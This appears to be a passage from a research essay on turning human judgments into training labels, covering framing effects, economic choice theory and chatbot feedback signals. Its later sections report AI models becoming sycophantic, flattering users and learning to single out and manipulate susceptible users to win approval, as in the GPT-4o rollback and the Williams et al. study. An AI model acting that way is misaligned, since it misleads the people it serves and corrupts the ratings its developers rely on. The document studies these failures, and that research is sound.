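The same doubt applies to a reassuring result in *PRISM-X*. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the descriptions of ideal AI behavior they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Most of them probably meant it, since people tend to know their general views better than their view of one unfamiliar answer. But in earlier experiments, which Wu cites, people noticed only a third to a half of the changes that researchers had secretly made to their moral and political answers. If participants in *PRISM-X*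 would have accepted half to two thirds of altered descriptions, they were only about 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely to agree with their real description as with an altered one. Asking them to write new descriptions before seeing the old ones would have been a stronger test.

Explanations can still show that a rater understood the answers, even if they don't show why she chose one. The developer should ask for her explanation while both answers are on the screen, and shouldn't assume that the reason she gives is what decided her choice. The developer should also make sure that the screen correctly shows which answer she chose. In later experiments with faces, people who had accepted a swapped photograph as their choice became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again, so showing a rater the wrong answer as her choice can create a preference for it.

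## Which judgment counts when a person's judgments conflict

Suppose a rater compares a frank answer and a cautious one to a question about a failing business. She picks the frank answer when it appears first and the cautious one when that appears first. A developer could keep her latest label, average the two or discard both, and each option would produce a slightly different model. Economists have the same problem when they use people's choices to work out which policy would serve those people best, and some of their solutions also work for labels.

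### Choices that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition". An ancillary condition is a frame, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on her behalf. A person unambiguously chooses A over B if she never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame. A rater who picks the frank answer in both positions passes this test. If a rater switches, Bernheim and Rangel leave the comparison open.

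One test for telling a frame from a feature of the options is whether it would still be there if someone else made the choice. A car stays red when a planner picks it for you, so its color is a feature of the car. A developer likewise chooses for the model's users. Bold type is still bold when a user reads the answer, so formatting is a feature of the answer. But a user normally sees only one answer, so an answer's position on the rater's screen is a frame.

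The rule can't produce circular preferences. Suppose a rater unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Shown all three answers, she couldn't pick B because A is there, C because B is there, or A because C is there, so she couldn't pick any of them. Now suppose she picks A over B, B over C and C over A when she sees the answers in pairs, but picks A when she sees all three. She still unambiguously chooses A over B and B over C. Only her choices between A and C conflict.

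Requiring that a rater never pick B over A is too strict for labels, because raters make mistakes. Someone who favors A nine times in ten would fail the first time she clicked the wrong button. A developer can instead check whether she picks A more than half the time in each frame. If she picks A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, position affects her choices, but she favors A in both positions.

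Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following whatever a person chooses most often across all frames. There is no neutral way to count frames, and people may decide best in an unusual frame. If nine of a developer's forms ask which answer is better and one asks which is worse, most labels will reflect the first wording only because the developer used it more.

### Leaving out misunderstood choices

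Bernheim and Rangel exclude a choice if the person misperceived her options because she overlooked something, forgot it or wrongly predicted what would follow. In their example, a man chooses one option after hearing both described, but chooses the other when part of the description is in writing. If he was reading in a dark room, they would go by the first choice. Evidence of such a mistake can be as simple as the person saying that she misunderstood, or a short test showing that she missed something important.

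This step closely resembles the information condition in consent, because both concern how a person reached her decision, not whether it was wise. If a rater chose summary A without knowing that it contained a made-up result, then chose B once she knew, the developer drops the uninformed label and keeps the other. A rater who still chooses A after learning this has made no mistake in Bernheim and Rangel's sense, because they call a choice a mistake only if it conflicts with what the person chooses when she understands her options.

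Exclusion is also dangerous because dropping choices can remove a conflict but can't create one, so a developer who drops enough of them can make almost any answer look unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether a conclusion depends on a disputed exclusion. Choosing the exclusion rule before looking at which answer each label favors would also help.

Some position effects come from misunderstanding. A rater may pick the first answer because she never finished reading the second, and the developer can check by asking her what the second one recommended. But if she can describe both answers accurately and still changes her choice when their order is reversed, the developer has no grounds to exclude either label.

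### Estimating preferences from one label per person

Bernheim and Rangel's test requires each person's choices in several frames. A developer often has only one label from each rater for a given pair, and if the rater is asked again, the first answer may influence the second. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, avoid this problem by comparing groups of people who saw different frames.

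Suppose a developer randomizes which of two answers each rater sees first, and 70% choose answer A when it comes first but only 40% choose it when it comes second. If position only pushes raters toward the first answer, anyone who picks A when it comes second would also pick it when it comes first, so 40% of raters choose A in either order. Likewise, the 30% who pick B when A comes first would choose B in either order. The remaining 30% choose whichever answer comes first.

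Goldin and Reck call people consistent if they would make the same choice in both frames. Here that is 70% of raters, and the share of them who prefer A is

a₂/(a₂ + 1 - a₁) = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3) = 57%

where a₁ is the share choosing A when it comes first and a₂ the share when it comes second. Among all raters, the share who prefer A lies between 40%, if everyone who follows position prefers B, and 70%, if they all prefer A. With 1,000 raters in each group, the margin of error on the 57% is about three percentage points. With 100 it is about nine, too wide to rule out an even split.

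Averaging the two orders gives 55%. People who choose by position add equally to both sides, which pulls the average toward 50%. Goldin and Reck point out that this can change the result of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose 75% of a representative group would let a model take sides in politics when "allow" is the first option, and 55% would when it is the second. The average of 65% falls short of a two-thirds requirement, but 69% of those who would vote the same way in either order are in favor.

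The method rests on four assumptions:

- The order of the answers doesn't change which one a rater prefers.
- Chance decides which order each rater sees.
- Raters who would choose the same answer in both orders really do prefer it.
- Position pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

Randomizing the order guarantees only the second of these. The third is the most doubtful for chatbots. If A flatters the reader, it does so in either position, so some of the 40% who always choose A may prefer B on reflection. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that is present in every frame they observe.

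The fourth assumption fails if some raters lean toward the second answer, perhaps because they remember it better. A different mix of people can then produce the same 70% and 40%.

| Type of rater | A first | A second | Share if nobody leans toward the second answer | Share if 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | A | A | 40% | 30% |
| Always chooses B | B | B | 30% | 20% |
| Picks the first answer | A | B | 30% | 40% |
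| Picks the second answer | B | A | 0% | 10% |
| **Consistent raters who prefer A** | | | **57%** | **60%** |

Without the fourth assumption, the data would still fit if up to 30% of raters leaned toward the second answer, so the developer knows only that at least 57% of consistent raters prefer A. The possible share of all raters who prefer A widens to between 10% and 100%, a range that is nearly useless.

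### When consistent people differ from the rest

Even if all four assumptions hold, the 57% describes only consistent raters. Raters who follow position may have different preferences. If 80% of them prefer B, only 46% of all raters prefer A (0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2), and the majority prefers B.

Goldin and Reck found a difference of this kind at a large American company that changed its pension plan. When employees had to sign up, 49.1% joined. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% did. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of these preferred to join. But when employees were grouped by pay, age, sex and race, the pension was more popular in groups where more people were consistent. After adjusting for these characteristics, they estimated that 75% of all employees preferred to join. The estimate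 was 69% under a model in which people keep the default when they have little to gain by changing it. All these estimates show a majority in favor, but they depend on assumptions about employees whose preferences the data don't reveal.

A developer can learn more by making raters less sensitive to the frame. Suppose it gives a random half of them extra time. In that half, 55% choose A when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so 45% now choose A whatever the order and 45% choose B. The extra time has made another 20% of raters consistent, and three quarters of those prefer B. The possible range for the share of all raters who prefer A narrows to between 45% and 55%, so the estimate of 57% was too high. This works only if the extra time doesn't make anyone less consistent or change which answer anyone prefers.

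These ranges also assume that raters who follow position have a preference. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks such people have no preference worth counting would analyze only the consistent group. The developer would then report that 40% of raters prefer A, 30% prefer B and 30% have no preference it can find.

### The inner rational agent

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them, which is called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychology gives no reason to think that such an agent exists. If it doesn't, correcting for these mistakes may not reveal any underlying preference.

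In a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. The two groups faced the same options, so the gap seems irrational, but nothing in the experiment shows which price is the mistake. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, someone who had both valuations prefers the mug to $2 and $10 to the mug, but the rule doesn't rank the mug against $5.

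Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then give him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do, but he may still find that neither is better overall. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by taking the one at the front. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking, but it would be arbitrary, and it would be no evidence of what Joe wanted all along.

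Hausman (2016) replies in *On the Econ within* that we can sometimes identify a person's corrected preference without supposing that she has an inner rational agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health, goes on sugar binges and regrets each one. It seems safe to say she would skip them if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) maintain in a rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'*, that this reply still relies on an inner rational agent.

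Hausman's example is convincing mainly because the woman's concern for her health and her regret both favor the same choice. A rater who chooses between two stock greetings by their position may have no other attitude that favors either one. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. A rater who wants the correct drug dose and picks the wrong one has made a similar mistake. Infante and colleagues' objection is strongest for matters of taste and trade-offs between values, where the experiments on constructed preferences also raise the most doubt.

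Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, considers a more modest version of purification, which looks for the preferences a person would have if she were rational, without claiming that she already has them. Suppose you are choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the woods, and you change your mind every day. Even if rationality requires you to settle on a ranking, there may be no particular ranking you should settle on, because your desires may not determine how much extra commuting the extra space is worth. Thoma concludes that purification can fail even if the standard theory of rationality is correct.

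She adds that when people's attitudes don't settle a question, analysts may settle it with their own values, for instance by assuming that everyone really prefers the healthier snack. A developer can do the same by assuming that raters who waver between a frank and a soothing answer really want the frank one. Frankness may be a good policy, but the developer should present it as its own decision, not as a discovery about raters.

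Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel avoid this error because they allow some comparisons to have no verdict. Infante and colleagues call their criterion "rather unhelpful", which is fair if a government has to choose one policy for everyone. A developer can more easily accept a missing verdict, because it can record a tie, collect labels on a clearer pair, or leave the model free to give either answer.

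### Norms in place of preferences

If some preferences don't exist until someone asks about them, a developer might aim at something other than preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms.

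"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that a preference for one answer over another leaves out much of what people value, such as whether the answer is better because it is kind or because it is honest. People may also hold values that they can't rank on a single scale, and a single reward can't represent such values. And the standard theory of rational choice doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. For example, a user can consistently prefer help with cheating his business partner, but a good assistant would still refuse.

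Norms can settle some conflicts that preferences can't. Suppose a pupil wants the finished answer when she is tired and a hint when she is rested. Her choices may not show which she truly prefers, but if a tutor's job is to help pupils learn, the tutor has a good reason to give the hint.

People still have to agree on the norms and judge whether an answer meets them. A rater deciding which of two hints teaches more may fear her employer, misread the question, lack a fact or favor the hint at the top of the screen. Her label therefore needs the same checks as before, even though it is now evidence about teaching rather than her tastes. When people negotiate the norms themselves, their votes carry authority in Coyne's sense, and a framing that sways those votes could affect every answer the model gives.

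Norms also leave many choices open. If several hints teach fractions equally well, it seems sensible to use the one pupils like best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give good reasons not to make preferences the only target of training, but developers would still need to know what people prefer.

### Second thoughts

A natural way to settle a conflict is to point it out and let the person reconsider. The statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself in the 1950s, as Infante and colleagues recount. He took two choices between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais had devised and rewrote them as a lottery with 100 tickets.

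| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. In the table, gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do gambles 3 and 4. On the other tickets, gamble 1 matches gamble 3 and gamble 2 matches gamble 4. His own theory therefore required him to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. He decided that choosing gamble 4 had been an error and switched to gamble 3.

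The theory required Savage to change one of his choices, but changing either would have made them consistent. Another person could study the same table and switch from gamble 1 to gamble 2 instead. The table also frames the choice by drawing attention to what the gambles have in common and away from the appeal of a guaranteed prize. Savage may have corrected a mistake or responded to a new way of presenting the question.

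Bernheim and Rangel similarly argue that asking a person to choose between her own conflicting choices does not by itself settle which one counts. Her answer is just another choice, and if it conflicts with an earlier one, giving it priority requires a justification. Asking her which of the two she endorses only produces another choice to justify, and her answers may never agree.

Calm reflection is not always neutral either. Suppose a widower prefers a soothing message to a practical one on the evening of the funeral, but reverses his preference a week later. His later judgment is calmer, but he may have forgotten how the practical message felt that evening. If the developer wants to know what helps people on the day of a funeral, the widower's first judgment may be the better evidence.

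People can also reflect on their tastes in general. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose that systems that recommend films or other content should learn what people think of their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. A system could tell her that she seems to like 1970s musicals and ask whether that is right. Ashton and Franklin say that these higher-level preferences are more stable than everyday ones, but concede that a system might manipulate them too. Because people often accept false records of their choices, a user's agreement is also weak evidence that the system has her tastes right.

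A later judgment deserves priority when the rater was in a better position to make it, perhaps because she had learned a relevant fact, finished an answer she had only skimmed, or recovered from being tired. The delay alone doesn't make the new label better evidence. Suppose a hurried label matches a rater's preference 60% of the time and a careful one 80% of the time, with independent errors. Their likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 4. If they conflict, the odds favor the careful label by 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1. If both labels were right 70% of the time, they would cancel out, whichever came last.

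A developer can test whether reflection removes the effect of a frame. In the earlier example, 80% of raters favor the frank answer when asked which answer is better, and 40% favor it when asked which is worse. The developer asks each question of a random half of the raters, then puts both questions to everyone, points out that the wording can sway people, and asks for a considered choice. If about the same share of each group now favors the frank answer, say 60%, reflection has removed the effect of the original wording. The developer should also vary the invitation to reflect, for instance by having some raters start with the case for the frank answer and others with the case for the cautious one. If the starting point affects their final choices, the invitation has replaced the original framing effect with a new one.

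## Approval given in conversation

Chatbot users give unpaid judgments of answers when they press a thumbs-up button, type "thanks", ask another question or paste a draft into an email. A company can collect millions of these signals for almost nothing, and they come from people who needed the answers. Someone asking about their own tax bill has more reason than a hired rater to care whether the answer is right.

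In other ways the user is in a worse position to judge. He usually sees one answer instead of two, and he can leave without rating it. If he has been talking to the chatbot for an hour, it may have changed how he sees his problem and so influenced his rating.

### What each signal could mean

A user may give a thumbs-up to report that they liked an answer, or to tell the AI to keep answering that way. Other signals are just as ambiguous.

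| Signal | Obvious reading | Other readings |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | "Keep doing this", or relief that a long task is finished |
| Thanks | The answer helped | Good manners |
| Carrying on | The conversation is useful or enjoyable | The answer left something out, or the user chats out of habit or loneliness |
| Accepting a draft | The draft says what the user wants to say | She is tired, or trusts the chatbot's judgment over her own |
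| Complaint or thumbs-down | The answer was bad | A new instruction, or annoyance at an unwelcome truth |

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been excellent. A developer who counts her reply as a complaint could teach the model to give everyone vegan recipes.

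Politeness makes thanks weaker evidence of satisfaction, because people also say thanks for bad answers. If 30% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users say thanks, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A thumbs-up may be stronger evidence because it takes a deliberate click. If 5% of satisfied users and 0.5% of dissatisfied users click it, the ratio is 10.

It can be hard to tell politeness from attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) let people say goodbye to a chatbot after a month of daily conversations, and 44% did, although it took extra time. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, so politeness probably doesn't explain all the goodbyes. People who said goodbye had also reported more sadness about conversations ending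 (65.6 out of 100, against 35.9).

### One answer and a choice whether to respond

A thumbs-up usually rates one answer without comparing it to others, as a preference would. A user may approve of an adequate explanation when she would have much preferred one she never saw. A company can show different answers to randomly chosen groups of users and compare their ratings to learn which answer gets more approval, but this doesn't show which one any particular user would choose.

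Even this comparison can go wrong, because users decide whether to respond. Suppose 1,000 people see answer A and another 1,000 see answer B, which is more flattering but satisfies fewer of them. If satisfied users are twice as likely to leave a rating when they see B, B could still receive more positive ratings than A.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up | 35 (5% of satisfied users) | 60 (10% of satisfied users) |
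| Thumbs-down | 6 (2% of dissatisfied users) | 8 (2% of dissatisfied users) |
| Positive share of ratings | 85% | 88% |

B wins although it satisfied fewer people, and collecting more ratings wouldn't correct that.

Anthropic warns that the people who rate Claude may not be typical of its users, and that ratings probably over-represent conversations that went notably well or badly. Rating a response also shares the full text of the conversation with the company, so someone who asked an embarrassing medical question may be less willing to rate the answer than someone who asked for a packing list.

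### Meta's thumbs-up predictors

Meta tried to use such signals in training the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, developed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and heavily people used the characters. Most of the training signal came from a reward model fitted to annotators' comparisons. The researchers also built models that predicted what a user would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or press thumbs-up.

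The researchers found that the predictors of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up had several biases that training could exploit. The predictors had looked promising at first because, in a small study, they tracked the reward model closely and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12.

Users often ignored an early clarifying question and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the thumbs-up predictor favored long answers over questions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, so their ratings rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well by recognizing the activity instead of judging the reply. Predictors also gave too much weight to how satisfied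 the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

The bias against clarifying questions can penalize a chatbot for being careful. Suppose a user asks for help with a visa. If the chatbot guesses her nationality, its reply gets a thumbs-up 5% of the time. If it asks her nationality first, the question gets a thumbs-up 1% of the time and the answer that follows gets one 8% of the time. Asking first earns more approval over the whole conversation, but a developer who trains on each reply separately will teach the model to guess, because users approve of the guess more often than the question.

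Nie and colleagues concluded that the predictors were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They kept two of them, one predicting whether the user would continue the conversation and the other whether the user would give a thumbs-up, as extra scores for choosing which of the models' replies to use as training examples.

The predictors' agreement with the reward model was weak reassurance because the reward model could be wrong too. On user conversations, it scored version 12's replies higher 70.7% of the time. Yet in a live test, version 12 hardly changed how regularly people used the characters, and those who used them did so 2.9% less heavily. Because the live tests measured engagement, even a version that did well in them might not have left users better off.

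### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

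OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It doesn't blame the ratings alone, because the update also included newer data and changes to memory, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

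OpenAI released the model because automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It later called the release the wrong decision. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on a model trained partly to be liked, since flattery can raise both the training reward and the trial score.

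OpenAI's explanation is a diagnosis after the fact, not an experiment that removed only the ratings. It is still important evidence because the company knew what it had changed and had little to gain from blaming its own training.

### Approval before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues offer the broadest evidence about what users approve of. Besides their one-week sample of 1.5 million conversations, they classified more than 500,000 that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the possibility that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Examples include confirming a conspiracy theory, calling a user's partner "toxic", and writing every message in someone's courtship.

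Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. The pattern held across topics, so more generous ratings from people who ask about relationships can't be the whole explanation.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had happened. Users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. The table combines the ratings with how often each problem occurred in the one-week sample.

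| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm | Thumbs-up share with potential | Thumbs-up share with signs of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found that week | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Well below average |

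The low ratings for value judgments and actions come partly from the method. The classifier often identified these harms from users' expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Someone who regretted sending a message but never returned to say so would not be counted among the harmed users, and her earlier thumbs-up would still count as approval of Claude's response.

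False beliefs were the exception because people usually don't know that they hold them. A user may regret sending a message once her sister replies angrily. But a user who thinks Claude has exposed a plot against her has no reason to regret the conversation until she stops believing in the plot. Users in this group wrote things like "you've opened my eyes", and some went on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Waiting to see whether users regret a conversation will therefore catch some bad advice but miss falsehoods that they still believe.

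The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more balanced reply. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the part that worried the researchers.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers had the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the reward model scored highest. Selection didn't much change the share of disempowering replies, so on these artificial prompts the reward model neither favored such replies, as users appeared to, nor penalized them.

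### Wanting more without benefiting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. Kirk and Davidson's team tested whether one can change without the other when a chatbot behaves like a friend. They adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

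After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people with warmer versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this gap grew. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet they rated the warmer versions no more helpful, and their emotional and social health did not differ detectably at the end of the month.

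A company that asked for ratings after one conversation would have overestimated how engaging people would find the warmer versions a month later. It would also have been wrong to treat a desire to return as a sign of benefit, since Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. The study fixed the schedule of conversations, though, so it measured what people said they wanted, not how often they would have returned on their own.

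Slingshot AI found a related problem in simulations of Ash, its mental health chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) generated several candidate replies at each turn and chose among them based on users' likely reactions. Choosing for user agreement alone produced 95% of the gain in predicted return visits that came from using a mixture of many signals.

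Choosing replies for agreement and similar signs of approval made the simulated users write shorter messages and show less distress. Zhu and colleagues attribute this apparent improvement to users disclosing less rather than feeling better. When they rewarded long messages instead, signs of distress and rumination increased. A mental health company therefore can't assume from the length of users' messages that a conversation is helping. In a live test, however, a policy trained on the broader mixture increased both return visits and signs of therapeutic progress.

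### When the answer changes the judge

A user can approve of an answer because it changed her opinion of herself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

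Ratings are hard to interpret when an answer has influenced the rater's own view of the matter. If an answer makes someone surer that her brother is to blame, she will think better of it for blaming him. Her rating then depends partly on how far the answer persuaded her, so it is poor evidence of whether the advice was sound.

A model trained on approval can also learn which users to flatter. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom gave approval when manipulated. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Extra safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

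Average ratings would barely reveal manipulation that targets a few susceptible users. If manipulation raises approval among 2% of users from 50% to 90%, overall approval rises by only 0.8 percentage points. A model can still learn this in training because manipulating a susceptible user earns a large reward and the conversation contains clues about who is susceptible. The simulations included susceptible users by design, so the results show that models can learn such targeting but not how often it happens in real products.

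### When training amplifies agreement

Training on approval makes a model more sycophantic only under some conditions, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, they divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

In the ideal result of RLHF, as before, training scales each answer's probability in proportion to exp(r/τ), where r is its reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The probability of agreeing with the false belief therefore rises exactly when

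average of exp(r/τ) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/τ) over correcting answers

Both averages give more weight to answers that the starting model writes more often.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time. Its corrections all get a reward of 0. Nine in ten of its agreeing answers are clumsy and get -1, while one in ten is charming and gets 3, so agreeing answers average -0.6, less than corrections. With a strong penalty for departing from the starting model (τ = 10), training reduces agreement slightly, to 29%. With a weaker penalty (τ = 1), agreement rises to 50%, because the average of exp(r/τ), where r is the reward, is 2.34 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. A few very popular flattering answers can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if people dislike most flattery.

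When the penalty is strong enough, only the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers matter. Suppose the reward model's formula fits people's choices, and let p be the share of people who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair of agreeing and correcting answers. Agreeing answers then have the higher average reward if ln(p/(1 - p)), averaged over the pairs, is above zero.

The reward can favor correction even when people prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because that answer endorses a dangerous drug dose. The average log-odds of preferring agreement are 0.9 × 0.41 - 0.1 × 4.60 = -0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

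Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others.

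The researchers also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users do. Someone who believes a myth about vaccines is likely to ask a question that assumes it, and then to approve of an answer that repeats it. An independent rater is less likely to believe the same myth.

Existing comparison data give this idea only mixed support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) measured whether people preferred the answer that validated the user more. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, voters preferred the more validating answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less validating one in 19.8%. But the effect was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

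The results for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims varied much more. The gap in favor of validating answers was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in an Anthropic dataset labeled by crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries, it was -2.3, so people slightly favored the less validating answer. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, participants and instructions. They contain comparisons between answers, so they may understate or overstate the bias in thumbs ratings of a single answer.

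### What complaints add

Companies still have reason to listen to users, because people who try to use an answer can discover faults that nobody else would notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much users' complaints help by asking AI models to improve faulty answers with and without feedback.

In one test, errors were planted in answers to 500 hard questions. For example, a database command was changed to delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. An AI model wrote the complaints for this test. Another test used real complaints from public chat records.

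| Faulty answers | Model revising them | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked an AI judge to compare the revisions in cases where only the one that used the complaint had fixed the problem. With planted errors, the judge chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one. With real complaints, the rates were only 34% and 54%. A developer relying on this judge would often have rejected the repair and concluded that the complaint was useless.

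The results for planted errors are more trustworthy, because people who checked whether the revisions had fixed the problem agreed well with the automated assessment for planted errors (kappa = 0.81) but only weakly for real complaints (0.24). But the AI that wrote the artificial complaints had exact information about what was wrong, which real users often lack. A revision can also address a real complaint that was itself mistaken.

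The study left out praise, so it can't show that complaints are better evidence, though there are good reasons to think they often are. Politeness encourages people to say thanks for a poor answer but rarely leads them to complain about a good one. A complaint can also name a fault that the developer can check, such as a missing file, whereas "great, thanks" leaves nothing to check. OpenAI suspects that user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but it still writes in its account of the rollback that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

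A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence. At the complaint rates in the earlier deleted-file example (20% after a mistake and 1% otherwise), users are only 1.24 times as likely to stay silent when there was no mistake as when there was one (0.99/0.80).

Complaints are biased too, because people also object to true answers they dislike. A developer who trains a model only to avoid complaints may teach it to stop correcting users or to conceal its failures. A safer approach is to check the answer when a user complains, and to train on the result. Complaints about taste, such as the request for a vegan recipe, can guide later answers to the same user without changing the model for everyone.

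### A thumbs-up for ending a friendship

Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that her friend Dana has canceled dinner three times in a month, and asks whether she should end the friendship. The chatbot replies that Dana is using her, that Maya has been far too generous, and that she deserves better. It also drafts a message ending the friendship, and Maya gives the reply a thumbs-up.

Her thumbs-up is good evidence that she liked the reply. If 10% of users who like such a reply press the button and 0.5% of those who dislike it do, the likelihood ratio is 20. Her thumbs-up is much weaker evidence of whether she would want this advice if she were calm and knew the facts, and the four conditions help explain why.

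Maya's approval was voluntary in the ordinary sense, but the reply praised her while advising her, and she may have been approving of the praise. To test this, the company could give other users the same advice without the compliments. If approval fell from 10% to 4%, most of the original approval would have depended on the flattery. The compliments would weaken the evidence whether or not anyone had intended them to win ratings.

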